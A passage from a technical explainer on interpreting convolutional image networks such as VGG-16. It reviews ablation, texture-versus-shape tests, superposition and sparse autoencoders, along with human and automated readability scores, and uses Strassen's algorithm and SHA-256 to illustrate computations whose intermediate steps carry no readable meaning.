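Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used ablation to test whether the important channels are the ones that match parts. For each of their 16 kinds of object, they removed each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet in turn and recorded how far the object's score fell, averaged over all images of that object. They called a channel discriminative if the fall was more than two standard deviations of the 256 results. On average, 9 channels were discriminative for each kind of object, and 105 were discriminative for at least one.

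The count of nine depends partly on the cut-off, since about 6 of 256 channels would pass anyway if the results followed a bell curve around zero. The result of removing the whole group is more convincing. The average score with all channels was 69.2. It fell by 48.6 without the nine or so discriminative channels, and by 28.8 without the other 247. The same images were used to choose the channels and to measure the effect, which favours the chosen ones, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

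The annotators' judgements for the same layer show what these channels respond to.

| The channel responds to | All channels | Discriminative channels |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else a person can identify | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing a person can identify | 78% | 18% |

Channels that matter for an object are therefore far more likely than average to have a nameable meaning, which may be why people who look at a few striking channels think most can be named. But more than half of the important channels don't match a part. Many of those in the third row respond to a piece of a part or to several parts together, such as a bird's wing and tail.

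Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs. Wheels mattered most for bicycles, doors and wheels for cars, and windows for buses. Channels tended to detect the more important parts better (a correlation of 0.65), but a part's importance was even more closely related to its size (0.87). The link between importance and detection may therefore arise partly because big parts are easier to detect and also matter more.

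### Texture or shape

Ablation can show that the network uses a channel that activates on cats, but not whether the channel responds to the cat's shape or to its fur. To test whether the network's answers depend more on shape or on texture, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two indicate different classes.

They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category, such as elephant skin or, for manufactured objects, many bottles side by side. All four networks they planned to test had classified every picture correctly. They then combined the two sets with the style transfer method that Gatys and colleagues had built on VGG-19, taking the content from an object and the style from a texture. They made five images for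 each of the 16 × 16 pairings of categories, 1,280 in all, including cats with elephant skin. They did not count images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

The score leaves out answers that match neither category:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
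| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG-16 had the strongest preference for texture. Training data explains much of this preference across networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Training a ResNet-50 on these images instead of the originals raised its shape share from 22 to 81 per cent.

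### Scrambled images

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, turned photographs into textures by matching only the Gram matrices of a network's activations, which ignore position. The textures keep pieces of the object but scatter them over the picture. People find many of these textures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent.

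The test somewhat favors VGG-16, because the method tunes each image to match statistics of a VGG network's activations and doesn't work for ResNets. Two other experiments don't have this problem.

In the first, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, networks that score each small patch of an image separately for every class and then average the scores, so they can't use the arrangement of the patches. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct class among its five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and its class scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16. BagNets learned to identify the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

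The second experiment masked patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. Suppose masking a headlight lowers the score for "car" by 1 and masking a wheel lowers it by 3. If the network treats the two parts independently, masking both should lower it by 4. For VGG-16, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect well once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts more. A network that only added up local evidence would give five loose wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle, and VGG-16 seems closer to this than its successors.

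A conv5_3 channel's receptive field is large enough for it to respond to a whole car, but the network's answers depend mostly on smaller pieces. A channel label such as "wheel" or "fur" is therefore more plausible than one such as "car" or "cat".

### What later tests changed

Researchers have since found several faults in the tests that use images with conflicting shape and texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masked the background and found that shape scores rose consistently across 86 networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the transferred textures carry colour and fragments of outline. They also point out that people in the original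 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the score. A network that identifies 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same shape share as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. The score also depends on which answers the network may choose. On average, convolutional networks identified 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures when they could choose any ImageNet class, but 20 and 30 per cent when they could choose only the test's own categories. They identified more textures than shapes in both cases, but the shape share rose from 16 to 40 per cent.

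Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from ordinary photographs, instead of using images with conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy a network kept. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroys the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges removes texture.

| Share of accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
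|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not on texture. By their own measure, the filter left about half of the fine variation in the images, so the 80 per cent may overstate how well the network does without texture. They didn't test VGG-16, though the ResNet-50 with basic training is probably the closer guide to it. Which information matters also varies with the task. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) found that local texture was enough to classify a set of animal pictures, whereas sketches required the network to combine distant parts. It also found that ImageNet classes differ in this respect.

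The newer results weaken the claim that VGG-16 uses only texture, but they agree with the older ones that a standard convolutional network can recognise an object even when its overall arrangement is lost. They don't show whether a given channel responds to a wheel's outline or to the pattern of its spokes. Testing the channel on images of wheels with smoothed texture, and on images of wheel texture without wheels, would help to settle that.

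### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Fur and outlines are at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks also learn from patterns that people don't notice at all. They call a pattern useful if its strength, f(x), goes with the correct label y (written as +1 or −1):

average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful pattern is robust if it stays useful after the worst possible change to the pixels within a small limit. Suppose a pattern's value averages 0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs. The pattern helps to tell them apart, but it isn't robust if an imperceptible change to the pixels can shift its value by 0.5.

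To test whether such fragile patterns are enough to learn from, they picked a new class for each training photograph and altered the pixels imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it that class. They relabelled the photograph to match, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

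| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is relabelled "cat" for training, a network that learned what people see would label ordinary dogs "cat" and score close to zero. The new network can only have reached 43.7 per cent by learning the imperceptible patterns, and those patterns must also be present in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped in the test.

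Ilyas and colleagues adjusted one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer of a standard network matched those of another. The result tended to still look like the first photograph. Training on such pictures, each labelled as the photograph it matched, still gave good accuracy on ordinary photographs. The image priors that make inversions and synthetic images readable therefore hide patterns the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

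That conclusion is too strong for a single channel, which might rely on fragile patterns heavily or hardly at all. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge two replies to their work. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set, though in the set with fixed labels this leak would lower the score. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that contain no useful patterns, so fragile patterns can't account for every adversarial image.

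*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile patterns are entangled with the robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. If so, the imperceptible change that made a ski slope image activate a "bed" channel may have been a faint version of a pattern that real beds produce.

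## Image elements spread over several channels

VGG's training doesn't require each channel to represent a single image element. Each filter computes a weighted sum of all the channels in the layer below, so it can detect an element spread over ten channels as easily as an element in one. Ablating a channel, or scoring it against a list of elements, treats the channel as if it had one meaning.

Mixed channels, called polysemantic in the literature, respond to several unrelated elements. For example, one channel in the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues responded to cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws. An element can also depend on several channels, none of which represents it alone. Both are likely because conv5_3 has 512 channels, while the hand-labelled Broden collection alone has labels for 1,197 elements.

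### Three elements in two channels

Suppose that two channels, A and B, respond to fur, grass and wheels as shown in the table, and that their activations add up when a patch contains two of these elements.

| Patch shows | A | B | A − B | B − A | A + B − 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Grass | 8 | 0 | 8 | −8 | −4 |
| Wheel | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −4 |
| Wheel on grass | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

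Both channels activate most strongly on fur, so someone labeling them by their top images would call both "fur". Any threshold on A low enough to include grass also includes fur, and the same is true of B for wheels. But among the first three patches, A − B is positive only for grass, and B − A only for the wheel. A weighted combination like this is called a direction, because the two activations are a patch's coordinates on a plane, and each image element moves that point a different way.

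With the threshold of 12, the sum A + B detects fur, so two channels are enough to represent three elements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and demonstrates it in small artificial networks, where it appears abruptly as conditions change and the elements' directions form regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

The last row of the table shows that a wheel on grass produces the same reading as weak fur, and the readings for grass and wheel both drop to zero. Superposition therefore works only if the elements rarely share a patch.

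The ReLU, however, acts on each channel separately, which favors lining elements up with channels during training. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that many channels in the early layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) clearly match one thing. The random rotations that Bau and colleagues used as a control also suggest that channels match elements better than arbitrary directions do, but well-chosen directions may still be better than channels.

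### Learning a direction for a named element

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this by learning a set of channel weights for each element in Broden. To find an element's pixels, they compute

M = σ(Σ wₖ × [Aₖ > Tₖ]), summed over the channels k

The score M at each position is σ(Σₖ wₖ[Aₖ > Tₖ]), where [Aₖ > Tₖ] is 1 if channel k is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. Each channel exceeds its threshold at 0.5 per cent of positions. The function σ maps the sum to between 0 and 1, and a position counts as part of the element if M is above 0.5. The weights wₖ were learned on one set of photographs and the IoU was measured on another. In a second task, each channel's map was averaged, and weights were learned to predict from these averages whether the element appears anywhere in the photograph.

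The table gives the share of elements for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel in AlexNet.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

In principle, a combination of channels can never do worse than a single channel, since it can give all the other channels a weight of zero. When it does worse in practice, the cause is how the weights were learned. Of the 133 elements for which the combination did worse at conv5 in the second task, 103 had at most 20 training photographs.

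Fong and Vedaldi also restricted the number of channels. When the task was to detect whether an element was present, accuracy peaked with about 50 of conv5's 256 channels for most types of element, and with about 15 for scenes. When the task was to find the element's pixels, 8 channels were enough for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Using more channels made the results worse for parts and materials, much as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found when they used all 256 at once.

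Fong and Vedaldi then applied the method to conv5_3 of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet or on scenes. Across AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the combinations scored two to four times as high as the best single channels. For AlexNets trained without human labels, the gain was five- to sixfold, which suggests that those networks spread elements over more channels. VGG-16 did better than GoogLeNet's last layer, which they attribute to VGG-16's finer grid of 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7.

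The pixel scores count only photographs that contain the element, so they don't penalise a "dog" combination that also activates on carpets in empty rooms. The presence task does penalise such false alarms, and the combinations did better on that task too.

Single channels also failed on ordinary examples. For many photographs of dogs or trains, the best channel's IoU was zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The combinations of channels gave sensible outlines even for most photographs where they scored low.

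The weights for finding a dog's pixels were most similar to those for cat (0.81, where 1 means identical proportions) and horse (0.73). Fong and Vedaldi also found that adding the weights for grass and blue and subtracting those for green gave a result closest to the weights for sky. But that similarity was only 0.17, about what the best of 682 random sets of 256 weights would reach by chance. The similarity between dog and cat is much better evidence that the weights reflect meaning.

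A learned combination of channels shows that a layer contains enough information to find the element, but not that the next layer uses that combination. Claiming that the network uses it still requires an ablation of the combination's direction instead of a single channel.

### Finding directions without labels

Net2Vec can only find elements on its list. Matrix factorisation looks for directions in the activations themselves. It starts with a table that has a row for each image position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

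activations ≈ amounts × directions

The second table holds a few directions, and the first gives the amount of each one at each position. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose amounts are as statistically independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so it can only add directions together.

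Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ICA, PCA and NMF in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They built a layer of 28 edge filters that differed in three properties: the angle of the edges, their spacing, and whether they ran from dark to light or light to dark. ICA recovered all three, PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none. In the first two layers of GoogLeNet, ICA with 16 directions also found all seven properties that they expected from earlier studies of the network's channels.

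The researchers judged these matches by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn of confirmation bias. They didn't attempt the higher layers, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. PCA and ICA return at most as many directions as there are channels, so neither could recover all three elements from A and B.

Sparse autoencoders can return more directions than channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations through a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero. For conv5_3, its input a would be the 512 activations at one position. It computes

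z = ReLU(W a + b)

â = V z

and training minimises

‖â − a‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The long list is z and the copy is â. Each entry of z has a direction and a threshold. In the example A + B − 12, the weights are 1 and 1 and the entry of b is −12. The matching column of V holds the activations that this entry adds to the copy. The first term of the loss penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many entries, and α sets the balance between the two.

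The fur patch shows the effect of the second term, the penalty, when every column of V has length 1. The patch's activations are (10, 10). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with 14.1 units of a diagonal "fur" column, or with 10 units each of a "grass" and a "wheel" column, 20 in total. The penalty is therefore lower for fur, which is correct. The wheel on grass has activations (8, 8), and its penalty is also lower for fur, at 11.3 compared with 16 for grass and wheel, even though grass and wheel is the correct answer.

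Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used this loss with α = 0.00086 and 16 times as many directions as the layer had outputs. At conv5_3, that ratio would give 8,192 directions. They trained autoencoders on five transformers and one convolutional network, a ResNet-50, and compared each direction with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The best match between a ResNet-50 direction and a point in the brain had a similarity of 0.59, averaged over the eight people, slightly higher than for any of the transformers. Since this is the best of many pairs, the average over all brain points, 0.23, is a fairer summary.

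Recent work has also looked at networks other than transformers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied how GoogLeNet's parallel branches specialise and found examples of superposition across layers. It leaves a full account of the network to future work. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds the sparse list into a convolutional network for galaxy images instead of fitting an autoencoder afterwards. The paper argues that an autoencoder has only two layers, which limits how accurately it can distil a layer's activations.

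An autoencoder's loss does not measure whether people can understand the directions it learns. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that an autoencoder can have many nearly perpendicular directions, use only a few at a time, and still return directions that mean nothing to anyone. They are also wary of assuming that a meaning must be a single direction, since some may need several dimensions and others become readable only after a mathematical change of coordinates.

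They also tested the usual measures of autoencoder quality. For transformers, they had one language model describe each direction from captions of the image patches that activate it, and another use the description to predict the direction's activation on other patches. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It did not agree with the standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder copies its input or how many entries it uses, and those measures did not agree with one another. An autoencoder that copies conv5_3 accurately may therefore still be hard to interpret.

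### Whether people can predict a response

Asking people to predict the response of a channel or direction is another way to measure how readable it is, and it needs no list of elements. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this for nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw the nine photographs that activated a channel most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

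The researchers drew 84 channels or similar units at random from each network and collected 30 answers for each. The networks, none of them a VGG, ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and they did worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped participants less than photographs did in every network where the researchers tried both.

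The 80 per cent accuracy applies to the easiest version of the test, where the two new photographs also came from the extremes of the channel's range. For two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, the researchers made the choice harder by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to chance. People had learned what drives a channel to its maximum but little about the rest of its range.

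Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful link between how often a channel outputs zero and how easily people could predict its activations. That 93 per cent of outputs in VGG-16's conv5_3 are zero is therefore no reason to expect readable channels there.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a fault in this test. They replaced the nine most activating photographs with ones from the middle of the channel's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have fallen to 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a transformer, ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the least activating ones. In the original test, they had scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Relative to these new baselines, the transformer scores higher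 than ResNet-50, by about 26 points to 23.

Participants in the tests see a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where a direction responds. In one test, they click on the spot in a new photograph where they expect a response. A click scores 50 where the response equals the photograph's average and 100 where it peaks. In the other test, they describe the direction in their own words. A model that compares text with images scores how well the description fits the photographs, and another model scores how closely different people's descriptions agree.

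Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the transformers had supervised training, like VGG. The other four are general-purpose models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The table gives each model's median scores.

| Model | Clicking | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
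|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four general-purpose models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on the first three measures. The chance level for the fit of a description is 0.19, so the differences in that column are larger than they look. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement, so confidence in a label is poor evidence that the label is right.

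The best predictor of a model's scores was how localized its directions' responses were in the image, but with only six models, such correlations are suggestive at best. Colin and colleagues may also have helped the supervised models by picking the directions that mattered most for ImageNet's categories. Their results fit the idea that training on labels makes directions easier to read, but they didn't test any convolutional networks.

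### An automated score that includes VGG

Tests with people are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the two-photograph test with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph, they compute

lean = average similarity to the most activating images − average similarity to the least activating images

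The program chooses correctly if the photograph that activates the channel more leans further than the other. The size of the gap determines the probability of a correct choice, and the score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

The scores closely matched people's results, with a correlation of 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single channels. Noise in the human answers limits the single-channel correlation to at most 0.82. The researchers also tested the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring channels in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the highest-scoring channels and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

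The study applied the score to more than 70 million channels and other units in 835 networks, including eight VGGs (11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, each with and without batch normalization). The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The study gives no separate figure for the VGGs, so their averages are known only to fall within that narrow range.

The study also used VGG-16 to measure how similar images look. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with DISTS, a similarity measure built on VGG-16's activations, the correlation with people's judgments fell from 0.80 to 0.70 for single channels. With LPIPS, which is built on AlexNet, it was about 0.5. VGG-16's activations are thus a decent guide to what looks alike to people, though not the best available.

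Across networks, layers that are wide compared with the rest of their network tended to score higher, and so did deeper layers, apart from the last tenth. Both patterns favour VGG's 512-channel layers in blocks 4 and 5. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and readability, but they tested only six models, too few to detect a link of this size.

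### The same method on an untrained network

A readable direction is interesting only if the network learned it. The simplest control is to repeat the whole procedure, with the same images, thresholds and scoring, on a network with the same design but random weights. Anything that appears equally often in both networks comes from the images, the design or the method. Nie and colleagues used this control when they showed that guided backpropagation can produce an image of a cat even when the network's weights are random.

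In the study with the automated score, the channels of a ResNet-50 scored well above chance for readability before any training. Their score rose to about 0.93 after one pass over ImageNet, then fell steadily over the remaining 99 passes while the network's accuracy improved.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on sparse autoencoders for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. As a lower baseline, they also fed the trained models random noise in place of each word. A language model then described each direction from the text that activated it. To test each description, a model used it to judge whether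 the direction responds to highlighted words in new text.

Descriptions of directions from random models often scored nearly as well as those from trained models, and far above the floor. Training made a clearer difference for the smallest models. Earlier work on single-layer transformers also found that such scores separate trained models from random ones, so the scores may separate them less well as models get larger.

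The content of the directions did differ. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract meanings. In the random models, most directions at every depth responded to one or a few words. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that language itself consists of many rare elements, and a random network preserves this structure well enough for an autoencoder to find it.

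Another control randomises the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed either the directions or the pattern of responses at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close on tests of whether a few directions can predict a property of the input (0.69 against 0.72) and whether editing directions changes the output as intended (0.73 against 0.72). This agrees with an older finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which Fong and Vedaldi cite, that the top patches for random directions in an image network also look coherent to people.

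In a convolutional network, the counterpart of a direction that responds to one word is probably a direction that responds to one colour or edge angle. Even filters with random weights pass on colour and edges. If autoencoders fitted to a trained VGG-16 and to a copy with random weights both find a direction that responds to large blue areas, "sky" is the wrong name for it, however high its score. Counting directions for objects and parts separately from those for colours and textures makes the comparison between the two networks much more informative than a single average score does.

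## Computations whose intermediate states mean nothing to a reader

Looking for directions instead of single channels still relies on a layer's activations representing image elements in some form. Some computations have no such representations between input and output, even when the output is clear. VGG's activations also become harder to interpret after the last convolutional layer, but for a less serious reason.

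### Numbers without a position

Each of the 4,096 numbers in fc6, VGG-16's first fully connected layer, is a weighted sum of all the activations from the last pooling layer, with a separate weight for every channel at every position. None of these numbers corresponds to a particular place in the photograph, so they can't be laid over it as a map.

Separate weights for each position let fc6 treat the same element differently depending on where it is. Suppose one conv5_3 channel responds to wheels and another to car windows. An fc6 channel might have a weight of 1 for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, and −1 for wheels at the top and windows at the bottom. If every response is 1, an upright car gives 2 and an overturned car gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A reader can't see where the wheel is from the fc6 activations, but its position still affects which channels are high.

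Network dissection can't score these channels because it compares areas. Looking at top images, measuring hit rates, generating synthetic images and covering parts of the photograph with a grey square all still work. The monarch butterfly channel that Gale and colleagues examined came from the same layer of AlexNet.

fc6 can produce a coarse spatial map when the network is given a larger photograph. The layer computes the same thing as a convolutional layer with 7 × 7 filters, and Simonyan and Zisserman converted it to one so that they could test their networks on larger images. A 384 × 384 photograph leaves a 12 × 12 grid after the last pooling layer, so the converted fc6 has 6 × 6 positions. But each position has a receptive field 404 pixels wide, wider than the whole photograph, and neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so the map gives only a rough idea of where a response comes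 from.

Ablation is also less informative in fc6 and fc7. Simonyan and Zisserman trained these layers with dropout, setting a random half of their numbers to zero at every step, so the network could not rely on any particular one. Removing a single fc6 channel should therefore do little damage even if the channel has a clear meaning. Inversion is more informative. Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to recover parts of objects from fc6 and fc7, which shows that these layers still hold information about what the picture contains. After conv5_3, a reader loses the easiest way to check what a number represents, but this is not evidence that the numbers represent nothing.

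### A shopping bill with a meaningless step

Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices produces intermediate values that have no meaning, although anyone can follow the whole procedure on paper.

Ann buys 1 loaf and 2 jars, and Ben buys 3 loaves and 4 jars. A loaf costs 5 euros and weighs 6 units of 100 grams, and a jar costs 7 euros and weighs 8 units. Multiplying the table of purchases by the table of prices and weights gives each person's bill and the weight of their shopping.

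```
        loaves jars            price weight           bill weight
Ann       1     2      loaf      5     6       Ann     19    22
Ben       3     4      jar       7     8       Ben     43    50
```

The ordinary method uses eight multiplications. For example, Ann's bill is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and both products are amounts of money. Strassen's method uses only seven multiplications.

| Product | Calculation | Value | Meaning |
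|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | (Ann's loaves + Ben's jars) × (loaf price + jar weight) | 5 × 13 = 65 | None |
| M2 | (Ben's loaves + Ben's jars) × loaf price | 7 × 5 = 35 | Ben's bill if jars cost as much as loaves |
| M3 | Ann's loaves × (loaf weight − jar weight) | 1 × −2 = −2 | Correction because loaves are lighter |
| M4 | Ben's jars × (jar price − loaf price) | 4 × 2 = 8 | Extra that Ben pays because jars cost more |
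| M5 | (Ann's loaves + Ann's jars) × jar weight | 3 × 8 = 24 | Ann's weight if loaves weighed as much as jars |
| M6 | (Ben's loaves − Ann's loaves) × (loaf price + loaf weight) | 2 × 11 = 22 | None |
| M7 | (Ann's jars − Ben's jars) × (jar price + jar weight) | −2 × 15 = −30 | None |

The four results are then sums and differences of the products:

```
Ann's bill    =  M1 + M4 − M5 + M7  =  65 + 8 − 24 − 30  =  19
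Ann's weight  =  M3 + M5            =  −2 + 24           =  22
Ben's bill    =  M2 + M4            =  35 + 8            =  43
Ben's weight  =  M1 − M2 + M3 + M6  =  65 − 35 − 2 + 22  =  50
```

Every step of Ben's bill has a clear meaning. It is what he would pay if everything cost as much as a loaf, plus the extra for the jars. Ann's bill starts from M1, which adds a price to a weight, and then subtracts M5, which is a weight, so not every step can be read this way.

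If we write the weights in grams, a loaf weighs 600 and a jar 800. M1 rises from 65 to 5 × 805 = 4,025, although nobody has bought anything different. Ann's bill is still 4,025 + 8 − 2,400 − 1,614 = 19. M1 changes with the unit of weight, so it isn't a bill, and it isn't a weight either.

M1 can still be explained by multiplying out its brackets. Two of the four resulting terms are not part of anyone's bill or weight: Ann's loaves times the weight of a jar, and Ben's jars times the price of a loaf. In the sum for Ann's bill, subtracting M5 removes the first and adding M4 removes the second. Adding M7 cancels the other unwanted terms and adds the cost of Ann's jars.

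Ablating M1 would be misleading. Setting it to zero changes Ann's bill to −46 and Ben's weight to −15, but leaves Ann's weight and Ben's bill correct. Someone who knew only this might call M1 "the part that handles Ann's bill and Ben's weight". That fairly describes where the method uses M1, but M1 doesn't stand for anything.

Strassen's method saves a multiplication by allowing such mixtures. In larger matrices, each entry of the small table can be a block, and applying the method again inside every block increases the saving. For two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, the ordinary method needs 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications, while Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. For n-by-n matrices, Strassen's method needs about n^2.81 multiplications instead of n³. A good procedure may therefore use a mixture where it saves work. A trained network is also under some pressure to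 save work, because it has a limited number of channels.

### SHA-256

Strassen's mixtures cancel before the end, but those in a hash function never do. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, which people use, for example, to check that nobody has altered a file. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, outputs 256 bits. Its designers wanted it to be practically impossible to find a message that produces a given output, or two messages that produce the same one.

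The program cuts the message into blocks of sixteen 32-bit words and stretches each block to 64 words. It keeps a state of eight 32-bit words, labelled a to h, and updates the state in 64 rounds. Each round uses one message word W and a fixed constant K:

```
T1 = h + S1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W
T2 = S0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

new a = T1 + T2        new e = d + T1
new b, c, d = old a, b, c
new f, g, h = old e, f, g
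```

All the sums wrap around at 2³². S0 and S1 each combine three rotated copies of a word. Ch takes each bit from f or g, depending on the bit in e, and Maj sets each bit to the value that at least two of its three words have in that position. Each of these steps is at least as easy to understand as a VGG filter.

After the first round of SHA-256, a reader can still trace how a change in the message affects the state. For the message "abc", the new a is 5d6aebcd and the new e is fa2a4622, in base 16. For "abb", they are 5d6aeacd and fa2a4522. The other six words are the same, so 3 of the 256 bits differ. After 64 rounds, about half the bits differ, as they would for two unrelated messages.

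No round destroys information. Six of the eight words are copies, and anyone who knows W can work out the other two and run the round backwards. A reader who has the message can compute every bit of every state. But a reader who sees only the state after round 40 can't tell whether the message was long or short, English or French. If some bit tracked such a property, cryptographers would treat it as a weakness and might stop using the function.

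The methods for reading VGG would all run on SHA-256 but return nothing useful. About half of all messages set a given bit of a late state to 1, so the bit's "top messages" have nothing in common. For any property of messages, the bit's hit rate and false alarm rate would both be 50 per cent. Forcing the bit to 0 in round 40 would change nothing for the half of messages where it is already 0 and scramble the entire output for the rest. Ablation would therefore show that every bit affects the output, but not what any bit is for.

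### A network that computes a hash

A neural network can carry out this kind of computation. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes how to build a transformer that calculates a hash from the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. The trading firm Jane Street published a network that does this kind of computation as a puzzle. The network output 0 for almost any text. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle, starting with all the network's weights but no description of what it computed.

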